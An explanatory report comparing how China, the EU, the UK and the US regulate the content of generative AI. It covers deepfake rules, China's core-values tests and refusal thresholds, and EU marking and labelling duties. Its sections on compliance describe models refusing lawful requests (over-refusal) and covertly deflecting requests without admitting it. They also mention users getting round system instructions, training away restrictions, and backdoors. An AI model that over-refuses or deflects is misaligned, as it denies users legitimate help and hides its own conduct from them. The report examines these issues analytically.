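# State-mandated content rules for generative AI: China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States compared

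## What content rules for generative AI are and how developers comply

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A content rule is a legal requirement about what such a system may, must or must not output, or how its output must show that a machine made it. Such a rule might apply, for example, when someone asks a video generator for a realistic clip of a candidate for office giving a speech she never gave. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have content rules, but the rules differ a good deal.

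In China the service would probably have to decline. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the basic regulation for AI services open to the public, prohibit "fake and harmful information" and infringements of a person's image or reputation.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires disclosure but does not forbid the clip. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give nearly this case as an example of a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that falsely appears to show something real. The company behind the generator must put a machine-readable signal in the file, and a campaign that publishes the clip must tell viewers that AI made it.

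British law has no rule aimed specifically at deepfakes of politicians. A 1983 election law makes it a crime to publish certain false statements about a candidate's character or conduct, but the fact-checking charity Full Fact says it is unclear whether a deepfake would count. In October 2025, a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party, and the police told him it did not meet the test for a crime. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that ministers have since rejected a specific ban, arguing that nobody can reliably tell what AI has made.

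In the United States, content rules for generative AI vary from state to state. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), a comparison of six jurisdictions for a free-speech think tank, ranks the country as the most protective of AI-generated speech because of the First Amendment. It also describes a patchwork of state measures on political deepfakes, whose reach depends heavily on how judges rule.

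### Five kinds of rule

The simplest content rule is a ban on a category of output. China's long list of bans includes incitement to subversion, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The EU's AI Act forbids far less, though a ban on intimate deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported.

A duty to uphold stated values differs from a ban on content, even when both appear in the same clause. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. A model can comply with a ban by producing nothing, but a values duty also applies to the answers it does produce. A summary of a historical event, for example, might contain no banned content and still breach the duty by giving the wrong impression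 of the Party.

Duties to mark or label AI-generated content mostly do not restrict its substance. Marking adds a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark or metadata, while labelling adds a notice that people can see or hear. China has required both since September 2025. Most of the EU's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains that generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Labelling unlawful content does not make it lawful, and the European Commission stresses that a system can meet every transparency duty and still fall under one of the AI Act's prohibitions.

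A legislature may also require a company to assess and reduce risk instead of specifying the output. The UK's Online Safety Act largely takes this approach. Its illegal content duty requires a service to assess and reduce the risk that it produces or spreads material that is already criminal. Dixon (2026), answering a parliamentary question for the government in *Elections*, confirmed that the Act covers digital impersonation that amounts to an existing offence, including false statements about a candidate. The duty therefore extends only as far as the underlying offence, so any uncertainty about the 1983 law also makes it uncertain what services must do. The EU puts a different risk duty on the developers of the most powerful models, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise because the law defines "systemic risk" poorly. A company unsure what counts as a risk may restrict more than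 the legislature intended.

Finally, governments can set conditions as customers. The US federal government requires the language models its agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. Companies that do not sell to agencies can legally ignore this condition. But developers tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a purchasing rule could well affect the models the public uses.

### Who the rules bind, and when

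European law divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the European Commission's examples, an advertising agency that generates a fake celebrity for a commercial is a deployer. The agency's staff designer is not a deployer, and neither is a client that ordered the commercial but left the use of AI to the agency. The Commission also says that a company that retrains another firm's generator and launches the result under its own brand becomes the provider of a new system.

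The Act's labelling duty mostly does not apply to private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it, although the provider must still have marked the file. This is a considerable gap for the clip of the candidate, since a supporter working from home can reach as many voters as a campaign can. The Act also does not treat a platform that only carries other people's content as a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but leaves their legal obligations to other statutes.

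China, by contrast, defines a provider as anyone who offers a service, including through a programming interface, so a start-up that rents another company's model counts. Its rules on synthetic media also place duties on technical suppliers and users. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, platforms that distribute content must check files for embedded identifiers and notify viewers. The European Commission encourages such measures but does not require them.

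Rules also differ in whether regulators check a service before it opens or afterwards. China requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it opens. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those that had skipped the filing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's technology ministry asked platforms on 1 March 2024 to get permission before deploying "under-tested" models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later but kept the language on labelling. The EU's transparency duties require no prior permission. A provider must have its marks and notices working when the system goes on the market, and the authorities check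 afterwards.

After approval, a Chinese provider that finds illegal output must stop the generation, correct the model through further training and report to the regulator. It can also face private lawsuits, but in China's first case about an AI hallucination (a falsehood that a model presents as fact), the Hangzhou Internet Court held that liability depends on fault. Legal 500 reports that the court expected providers to take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, to correct errors and to warn users of the system's limits.

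These arrangements give developers different incentives. Approval in advance encourages them to build models that pass the regulator's test, for which Chinese standards set pass marks. Liability afterwards encourages caution in doubtful cases, because developers are penalized for giving bad answers but seldom for withholding good ones. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI developers legal scholars' argument about intermediaries that a firm penalized only for blocking too little will block too much. In a language model, the result is over-refusal, meaning that the model refuses lawful and harmless requests.

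### Where a provider can comply

Compliance filtering is everything a provider does to keep outputs within the law, whether by changing the model itself or by adding software around it. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model as the technological foundation and the system as the application on top, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface and moderation tools to a model. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy includes any restrictions in the weights but not those in the surrounding software, which stay on the provider's own service.

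**Training data.** The provider chooses the large collection of text or images from which a model first learns. An image generator trained without nude photographs will have trouble producing a convincing one. China regulates this stage directly, requiring lawful sources and effective measures to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. Liu and colleagues cite research that found state-controlled media in training collections and showed that exposure to it can make a model's portrayals of the leaders and institutions it promotes more favourable. The effects of training data are stored in the model's weights, so they are present in every downloaded copy. To reverse an omission, a later user has to supply the missing material through more training or in the request itself.

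**Post-training.** After its first training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably decline any kind of request. Post-training teaches it to decline some. Staff write sample requests together with the answers they want, some of which are refusals. Raters then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The model generalises from these examples to similar requests, which makes the method powerful but also causes much over-refusal. For example, a model trained to decline fake speeches by candidates may also decline an obvious parody. Under Chinese law, providers that use human taggers for this work must write clear tagging rules, check samples of the tagging and train the taggers in what the law requires. Restrictions from post-training are stored in the model's weights, so downloaded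 copies keep them, although a downloader with some skill and computing power can often train them away.

**System instructions.** Before a conversation starts, the service usually gives the model a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, such as "Do not depict real candidates." A provider can rewrite these instructions within minutes of a court ruling and use different ones in different countries. However, how reliably the model follows them depends on its training, and determined users find wordings that get round them. A downloaded copy of the model does not include the instructions, so its new operator can write different ones or use none.

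**Classifiers in the serving stack.** The serving stack is the software around the model that checks prompts and answers on the provider's own service. It may include a list of forbidden words and classifiers, which are models trained to sort material into categories such as "sexual image of a real person". One classifier can stop a prompt before it reaches the main model, and another can block the finished answer. Companies can buy or download these tools separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares Llama Guard, a classifier that a company runs on its own machines, with services from Microsoft and Amazon to which the company sends its text for checking. A downloaded copy of the main model includes none of these tools. Whoever runs the copy can add a classifier, but the model will work without one.

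**Blocking by country.** A provider can also block users from a given country, or disable a feature there, based on network address, telephone number or payment details. This may be the cheapest option where a market is small and its rules are demanding. It can also limit a foreign company's legal exposure. For example, the European Commission considers that unauthorised use of a system's output in the EU should not by itself bring a provider under the transparency duties if it never offered the system there. States can also act against services themselves. When a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, China's internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Geographic blocks do not affect copies of a model that people already have.

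Outside observers often find it hard to tell which of these layers produced a given result. Liu and colleagues, who tested ten models, acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate restrictions in the weights from restrictions in the serving stack. The law does not always distinguish well between the layers either. The EU's marking duty applies to systems, not models, so a developer that publishes only the weights of an image model does not have to build in marking, although the Commission encourages it to. Whoever turns those weights into a working generator and offers it to the public takes on the duty.

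### Alignment and the law

Most of these techniques come from work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow their intended aims and values. Developers commonly describe the goal as a model that is "helpful, honest and harmless", a phrase which researchers at the AI company Anthropic popularised in 2021. A helpful model does what the user needs. An honest model does not assert falsehoods or create false impressions, including about itself. A harmless model does not assist with serious injury to the user or others. These goals often conflict even without legal requirements. For example, the safest answer to a medical question may be useless to the patient.

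Whether a legal restriction serves these goals or conflicts with them depends largely on the form it takes in the model's answers. A model can refuse a request explicitly, or it can deflect by avoiding the request without admitting it. Asked for the clip of the candidate, a generator that deflects might return a video of an unknown woman at a lectern, and the user could not tell whether the system had misunderstood or had held back on purpose. Both responses make the model somewhat less helpful, but deflection is also less honest and harder for an outsider to detect and count. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found in 2025 that outright refusal had become rare among the eight models they tested. They also found modest evidence of a softer practice in which a model responds with arguments against the position the user wanted it to defend. This is not quite deflection, since the user can see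 what has happened, but a count of refusals would miss it too.

### Why rules written for posts fit badly

Much of the law on harmful online content developed around posts. A post has an author who meant something by it, and it exists in a fixed form before a moderator sees it. Platforms can remove posts, restore them on appeal and publish how many they removed.

A chatbot produces an answer when someone asks for it, often for a single reader, and a slightly different wording may produce a different answer. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions on a model therefore apply to requests, which don't form a fixed set that can be reviewed, and that usually only the user who is refused sees the refusal. They add that these restrictions affect work that platform moderation never did, such as drafting a letter, translating a leaflet or planning a meeting. When a platform removes a call to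 protest, the organiser can still write another, but a model that refuses to help write one intervenes much earlier, at the drafting stage.

Authorship is also hard to assign. The user had the idea for the candidate's speech, the model generated the words and pictures, and the provider trained the model without knowing that this candidate existed. If an offence depends on intent, the only obvious defendant is the user, who may have meant the speech as a joke. American law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, but it is doubtful how far that protection covers text generated by a company's own model.

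Generators also lack context that the rules depend on. Under the AI Act, whether a clip counts as a deepfake depends partly on where it will appear and what its audience will expect, and evident satire needs only a discreet disclosure. A moderator looking at a post can see most of this context, but a generator has only the prompt. The EU handles this by dividing the work between the provider, who marks all output without knowing how it will be used, and the deployer, who knows where the clip will appear and decides whether it needs a label and what kind.

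China assigns responsibility more bluntly. Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content, so a company is responsible for what its model generates, much as a publisher is for what it prints.

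## China: core socialist values and the tests a model must pass

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. The Measures state a provider's duties in broad political language. A separate technical standard sets numerical limits for those duties, such as how many of 1,000 test answers may contain banned content. A company preparing to launch a chatbot works mainly with these limits.

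The final Measures are milder than the draft the CAC published for comment in April 2023. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) wrote that the final version shows greater tolerance for immature services and puts more emphasis on innovation. In Article 3, the Chinese central government also committed to giving development and security equal weight.

### Core socialist values as a legal term

The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. Four are goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four are for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four are for individuals (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). China added the values to its constitution in 2018. The Interim Measures do not define the phrase or explain how a chatbot could uphold values such as friendship or the rule of law.

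In practice, the phrase "core socialist values" gets most of its meaning from the list of banned content that follows it in Article 4. Some items, such as the promotion of terrorism, have close equivalents in other countries' laws, but others are far broader. The article bans content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines "social stability", with no exception for accuracy, so a truthful account of a famine or a bank run could arguably fall under either ban. Article 5 encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting", though there is no penalty for content that merely lacks these qualities.

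### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities, industry associations and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A bank whose model only drafts memos for its own analysts is therefore exempt, and so is a Chinese company whose chatbot serves only customers abroad. Providers must also follow any separate state rules for AI in news, publishing, film or the arts.

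The Measures regulate services, and publishing the weights of an open-weight model does not obviously count as providing one. But developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public chatbots on models whose weights they release, so a model that people download abroad may well have gone through the Chinese tests.

### Filing before launch

The Measures do not define which services have enough influence on public opinion to need a security assessment and filing, but the number of filings suggests that companies and officials read the requirement broadly.

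A generative AI product normally needs two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the CAC's provincial office. The central CAC then completes the service filing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, which local offices handle themselves. A live service must display its model's name and the filing or registration number.

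The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services filed and 955 apps or functions registered by 31 October 2026. The 133 services filed in September and October include three that run on phones and one human-like companion service, a type also covered by its own 2026 rules. Foreign companies file too. The business outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to its report that Apple Intelligence had completed filing for tablets and laptops.

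MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year. China therefore added 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The CAC's notice gives no figure for failed applications, so the totals do not show how hard the assessment is to pass.

### From values to 31 risks

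Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, wrote the tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, called on providers to assess their services and submit the report when they filed. The version now in force is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which was issued in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Some of the companies that take the tests helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

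"GB/T" means the standard is recommended, and the law does not strictly require companies to follow it. But the standard's introduction lists support for filing and registration as one of its purposes. A company that ignored the standard would have to find another way to persuade the CAC that its service was safe.

Both versions list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values (eight risks, which closely follow the bans in Article 4)
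- discrimination (nine risks, covering ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and a residual category)
- commercial violations (five risks, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets)
- violations of other people's rights (seven risks, such as defamation and invasion of privacy)
- failures in sensitive services such as medical advice (two risks: grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user)

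Article 4 imposes a positive duty to uphold values, but the 2025 standard tests only for eight kinds of prohibited content. An answer passes on core socialist values if it contains none of them, whether or not it promotes patriotism or harmony. The 2024 document came closer to a positive duty by requiring providers to screen users' input to guide the model towards "positive" content. The 2025 standard has no such clause, although services suitable for minors must still actively display content that is good for them.

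The 2025 standard also drops TC260-003's ban on training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, a category that includes much of the foreign internet. It omits a paragraph telling providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself. It adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, and a section on models that run on a user's own device. Those devices must have a security module that reviews the model's output with tools such as keyword lists and logs what it finds.

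### The thresholds

The table gives the main figures in GB/T 45654-2025. "Clean" here means free of the listed risks, and "type" means text, images, audio or video.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% clean |
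| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | At least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk, with weekly updates |
| Model answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% clean |
| Model answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
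| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a separate bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

These figures are almost the same as in 2024, but their status has changed. TC260-003 set out the tests in its main text. In the 2025 standard, only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers remain in the main text, and the other figures appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still requires a model to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal content, and to answer everything else, but it doesn't attach numbers to that requirement.

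Companies can choose much of the content themselves. The eight core-values risks and nine discrimination risks account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 required keywords, and the company chooses the subjects of the rest. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of those 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, which leaves the company to choose the subjects of the other 870. Companies should update their question banks at least once a month.

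The 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. Read literally, this means a provider cannot make a failing model pass by filtering its output. Some of the restriction therefore has to come from training, so it carries over into downloaded copies of the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a company preparing a text-only chatbot considers a web forum as a source of training data. It samples 1,000 pages and finds illegal or unhealthy content on 62 of them, or 6.2%, so it may not collect from the forum. A news site with 41 such pages in 1,000 falls within the limit. The company may collect from the site, but it must then sample the collected material and filter all of it before training.

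Staff then read 4,000 items from the filtered data, of which at least 3,840 must be clean. They find 130 bad items, so the data pass this check at 96.75%. Software must also check a tenth of the data, here 5 million of 50 million documents, and may flag no more than 100,000. It flags 120,000, so the data fail this check at 97.6%. The data must pass both checks, so the company has to filter them again.

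Once the model is ready, the company tests it on questions from its bank. Staff judge 931 of 1,000 answers to be clean, and software classifies 912 as clean in a separate sample of 1,000. Both results exceed 900, so the model passes, even though staff found banned content in 69 answers. The failure rate in everyday use would presumably be much lower, because the company must choose test questions that cover all 31 risks.

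The next tests measure refusals. The model refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it also refuses 22 of the 300 questions it should answer, above the maximum of 15, so it fails for being too cautious. The company retrains it with more examples of acceptable answers to sensitive questions. When tested again, the model refuses 286 of the questions it should refuse and 14 of those it should answer, so it passes.

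### What the limit on refusals protects

A model that refused every question would do very well on the content test, since a refusal contains no subversion or obscenity. The limit on refusing acceptable questions prevents companies from passing this way. It also covers subjects that a cautious company might prefer to avoid. The bank of acceptable questions must include at least 20 on each of 13 topics, among them China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A refusal to explain how the National People's Congress works, for example, would count against the provider.

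However, the limit does not protect questions on any particular event, because the company writes the question bank itself. It could fill the history quota with questions about the Tang dynasty and leave out the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. It could also put questions about 1989 in the bank of questions the model must refuse, where the model would lose marks for answering.

The limit also does not ensure that answers are useful or honest. It counts refusals, so a deflection or a recital of the government's position may well pass as an answer. The standard pushes answers towards the official view in one respect, because it requires providers to bring them closer to "mainstream perception" as well as to common scientific knowledge.

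A model can have a low overall refusal rate and still refuse every question on one topic. If 20 of the 500 questions in the bank concerned Chinese history and the model refused all 20, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and those refusals alone would give a rate of 4%. The model would usually pass if it refused almost nothing else.

The standard's limits on over-refusal are even weaker for specialised models. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, may leave Chinese history out of the questions its model should answer, but must then include the subject among the questions its model should refuse. The chatbot is therefore tested on whether it refuses ordinary history questions.

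### How companies comply and who checks

The standard separates labelling that teaches a model useful skills from labelling that makes its answers safer, and requires a second person to approve every item of safety labelling. Providers must also employ monitoring staff, whose duties include keeping up with national policy. In 2024 a provider had to act against a user, for example by suspending service, after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. Providers may now choose the threshold but must publish it.

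Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) gives examples of what AI developers have done. It says Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints. Zhipu built a model that reviews both text and images and cross-checks long conversations in which a user's apparent intention changes. DeepSeek added software that detects anomalies during data collection and preparation. The CAC supplied this account to the state news agency, and it contains no measurements of how well the tools work.

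A company usually makes the first check on its own model. TC260-003 allowed a provider either to assess itself or to hire an outside assessor. If it assessed itself, at least three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. A provider could report that it had not met a requirement if it explained why. If its measures had fallen short, it also had to explain how it planned to comply.

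The 2025 standard has no signature rule, but it gives more detail on what assessors should examine. They should read training records, interview monitoring staff and question the live service. The CAC's offices receive the filings, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data, tagging rules and algorithms when inspectors ask.

It is unclear how strictly these rules are applied. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts in its preface that the more stringent measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. It particularly notes the detailed new rules on personal information and copyrighted works. Political content may be different, since a company that gets it wrong risks more serious consequences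 than a copyright complaint.

### Penalties and enforcement campaigns

The Interim Measures contain few penalties of their own. Article 21 refers to other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law, and where those laws set no penalty, it allows regulators to issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 therefore changed the penalties a provider could face.

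Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary, compares the old and new fines for failing to stop the spread of illegal information. Previously, regulators could fine a business only if it ignored an order to correct the problem or the case was serious, and the maximum was 500,000 yuan. They can now fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan immediately. The maximum rises to 2 million yuan if the business ignores an order or the case is serious, and to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are particularly serious. The person responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Even the maximum fine is small for a company the size of Alibaba, and an order to suspend its chatbot would probably cost it far more.

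The amendments also gave the law its first article on AI. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power. The article adds no new content rule. A separate change allows China to hold people and organisations abroad responsible for any activity that endangers its cybersecurity, whereas the old law covered only harm to critical infrastructure. When Greenberg Traurig wrote its summary, it had found no announced cases against foreign companies.

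The CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications shows how enforcement works after launch. From April to early July, it targeted unfiled models, weak filtering, missing labels and data poisoning (planting misleading material in the data AI systems use). Xinhua reported action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and the removal of more than 6 million pieces of content. Regulators also had nine open-source datasets taken down. Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI apps had filed, so an unfiled service may struggle to reach users even if no official notices it.

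The second phase focused on how people use AI. By early September regulators had removed another 5.61 million items and dealt with about 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include fake disaster footage, sexualised videos of public figures, violent cartoons aimed at children and crude AI remakes of classic novels. Several platforms had AI agents that produced pornographic conversations.

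None of the published cases concerns criticism of the government or the Party. This is only weak evidence that political content goes unpunished, because the CAC chose the cases as public warnings and had little reason to publicise forbidden opinions. Such cases may also be rare, because a provider that has trained its model on the core-values tests and blocks sensitive keywords may produce little political output for regulators to find.

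The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) proposes a full revision of China's general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. Article 3 of the draft would require every internet information service to uphold the leadership of the Party and take core socialist values as its guide. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) summarises a new section on AI, which would require labels and forbid providers from forcing AI features on users or using algorithms to disrupt public opinion. Public comments closed on 2 August 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, noted that China's main planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law in the same month as the draft.

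### The official case and the free-expression objection

Chinese officials present the rules as a way to develop AI without disorder. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) describes the aims as supporting research and reducing emerging risks. The Interim Measures are also meant to protect national security, the public interest and individual rights. Many of the 31 risks concern harms that other governments also regulate, such as discrimination, defamation and the misuse of personal information.

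Two Chinese legal scholars made a fuller argument to the state broadcaster when the CAC published the draft revision. In CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), Wang Limei of the China University of Political Science and Law argued that prior approval keeps services with basic security faults off the market. Wang added that platforms should take real responsibility for the content they carry instead of relying on legal immunity afterwards. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that offenders often reopen under a new name, and that a shared blacklist would stop them. Both were discussing internet services in general, but the argument for checking in advance applies at least as well to a chatbot, which can repeat a fault to millions of people before anyone reports it.

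The free-expression objection mostly concerns the eight core-values risks. "Harming the national image" could describe almost any serious criticism of the government, and the government decides what qualifies. International human rights law allows limits on speech only where they are set out in law and are necessary for certain purposes, which include national security, public order and other people's reputations, but not a state's own image. This rule is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified.

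Georgetown's translators make a similar distinction in their preface to TC260's 2024 document. They say that risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information are widely recognised abroad, but that the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to the "tightly censored" Chinese internet. The official case is strong for the shared risks, but it does not explain why a model should fail a safety test for giving a true answer that embarrasses the state.

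Testing before launch also makes the restrictions hard to challenge. The standard does not require companies to publish their keyword lists or question banks, so outsiders cannot check which subjects a developer has trained its model to avoid.

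## The European Union and China: marking and labelling machine-made content

The EU has no equivalent of China's question banks and refusal limits. Its main content rule for generative AI, Article 50 of the AI Act, concerns disclosure. Like China's labelling rules, it is meant to let people find out that content is machine-made. But China gives platforms and ordinary users duties that the EU mostly reserves for companies and professionals.

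### What Article 50 requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, contains two duties for providers and two for deployers.

A provider whose AI system deals directly with people must design it to tell them, by the start of the first conversation, that they are dealing with AI. The provider can omit this notice where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, though the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* recommends reading that exception narrowly. The duty also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, an agent that contacts a restaurant to book a table should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

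Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and people must have some means of detecting the mark. The guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages that only other machines will read. The Act itself exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's material. The European Commission counts spelling correction, red-eye removal and translation as exempt, but not summaries or face swaps.

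One of the deployers' duties has little to do with generated content. Anyone who professionally uses AI to read people's emotions, or to categorize them by their faces or other biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

The other duty is to label deepfakes and some text. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented influencer can be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The deployer's intentions don't matter, and it may be enough that the content would fool children or elderly people in its likely audience. The definition also covers some advertising, such as an AI image that makes a product look better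 than it is.

Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. The guidelines give "evidently" a strict meaning. A video needs the ordinary label if its audience might not realise that it is satire, even though the label may spoil the joke. So does a deepfake that mixes creative and informative content.

Text needs a label only if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. A newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council needs a label, but a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user does not, because nobody has published it. Even published text on such a matter needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg therefore advises companies that the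 law does not require them to disclose every use of AI.

The European Commission expects real review, including fact-checking, and a text loses its exception to the labelling rule if AI substantially changes it after an editor has approved it. But publishers do not have to document the review of each article, so a regulator may find it hard to prove that nobody read a particular article. The label will probably appear mainly on sites that admit to publishing machine-written articles unread.

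### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the marking deadline for older generators to 2 December. The extra time applied only to marking, so an older chatbot still had to identify itself as AI from August. The law firm Cooley notes that the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The regulation also added prohibitions, including the one on intimate deepfakes. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but earlier text on matters of public interest needs one if a deployer publishes it after that date.

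Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and anyone can file a complaint.

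The Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible, but doesn't explain how to achieve this. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out methods. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, and published the Code on 10 June, according to the European Commission's page of the same title. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July.

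Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate for showing compliance. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods work, and the Commission suggests that it compare them with the Code's, measure by measure. In practice, the Code probably sets the standard for these companies too.

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, Bontcheva and colleagues require two layers of marking: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark is enough, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs none. Providers must offer a detector, generally free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together in some way, so that someone checking a picture does not have to try every company's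 tool.

Deployers who sign can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label built around the letters "AI". Either must be noticeable without any action by the viewer, and in a video it should reappear after breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. Deployers can disclose deepfakes in a film's credits or on an exhibition's ticket.

### How marks on files work

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. A generator can add a statement such as "made by this company's AI at this time" and protect it with a digital signature. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's content, and the provider signs the hash and the statement with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the content or the statement, the check fails.

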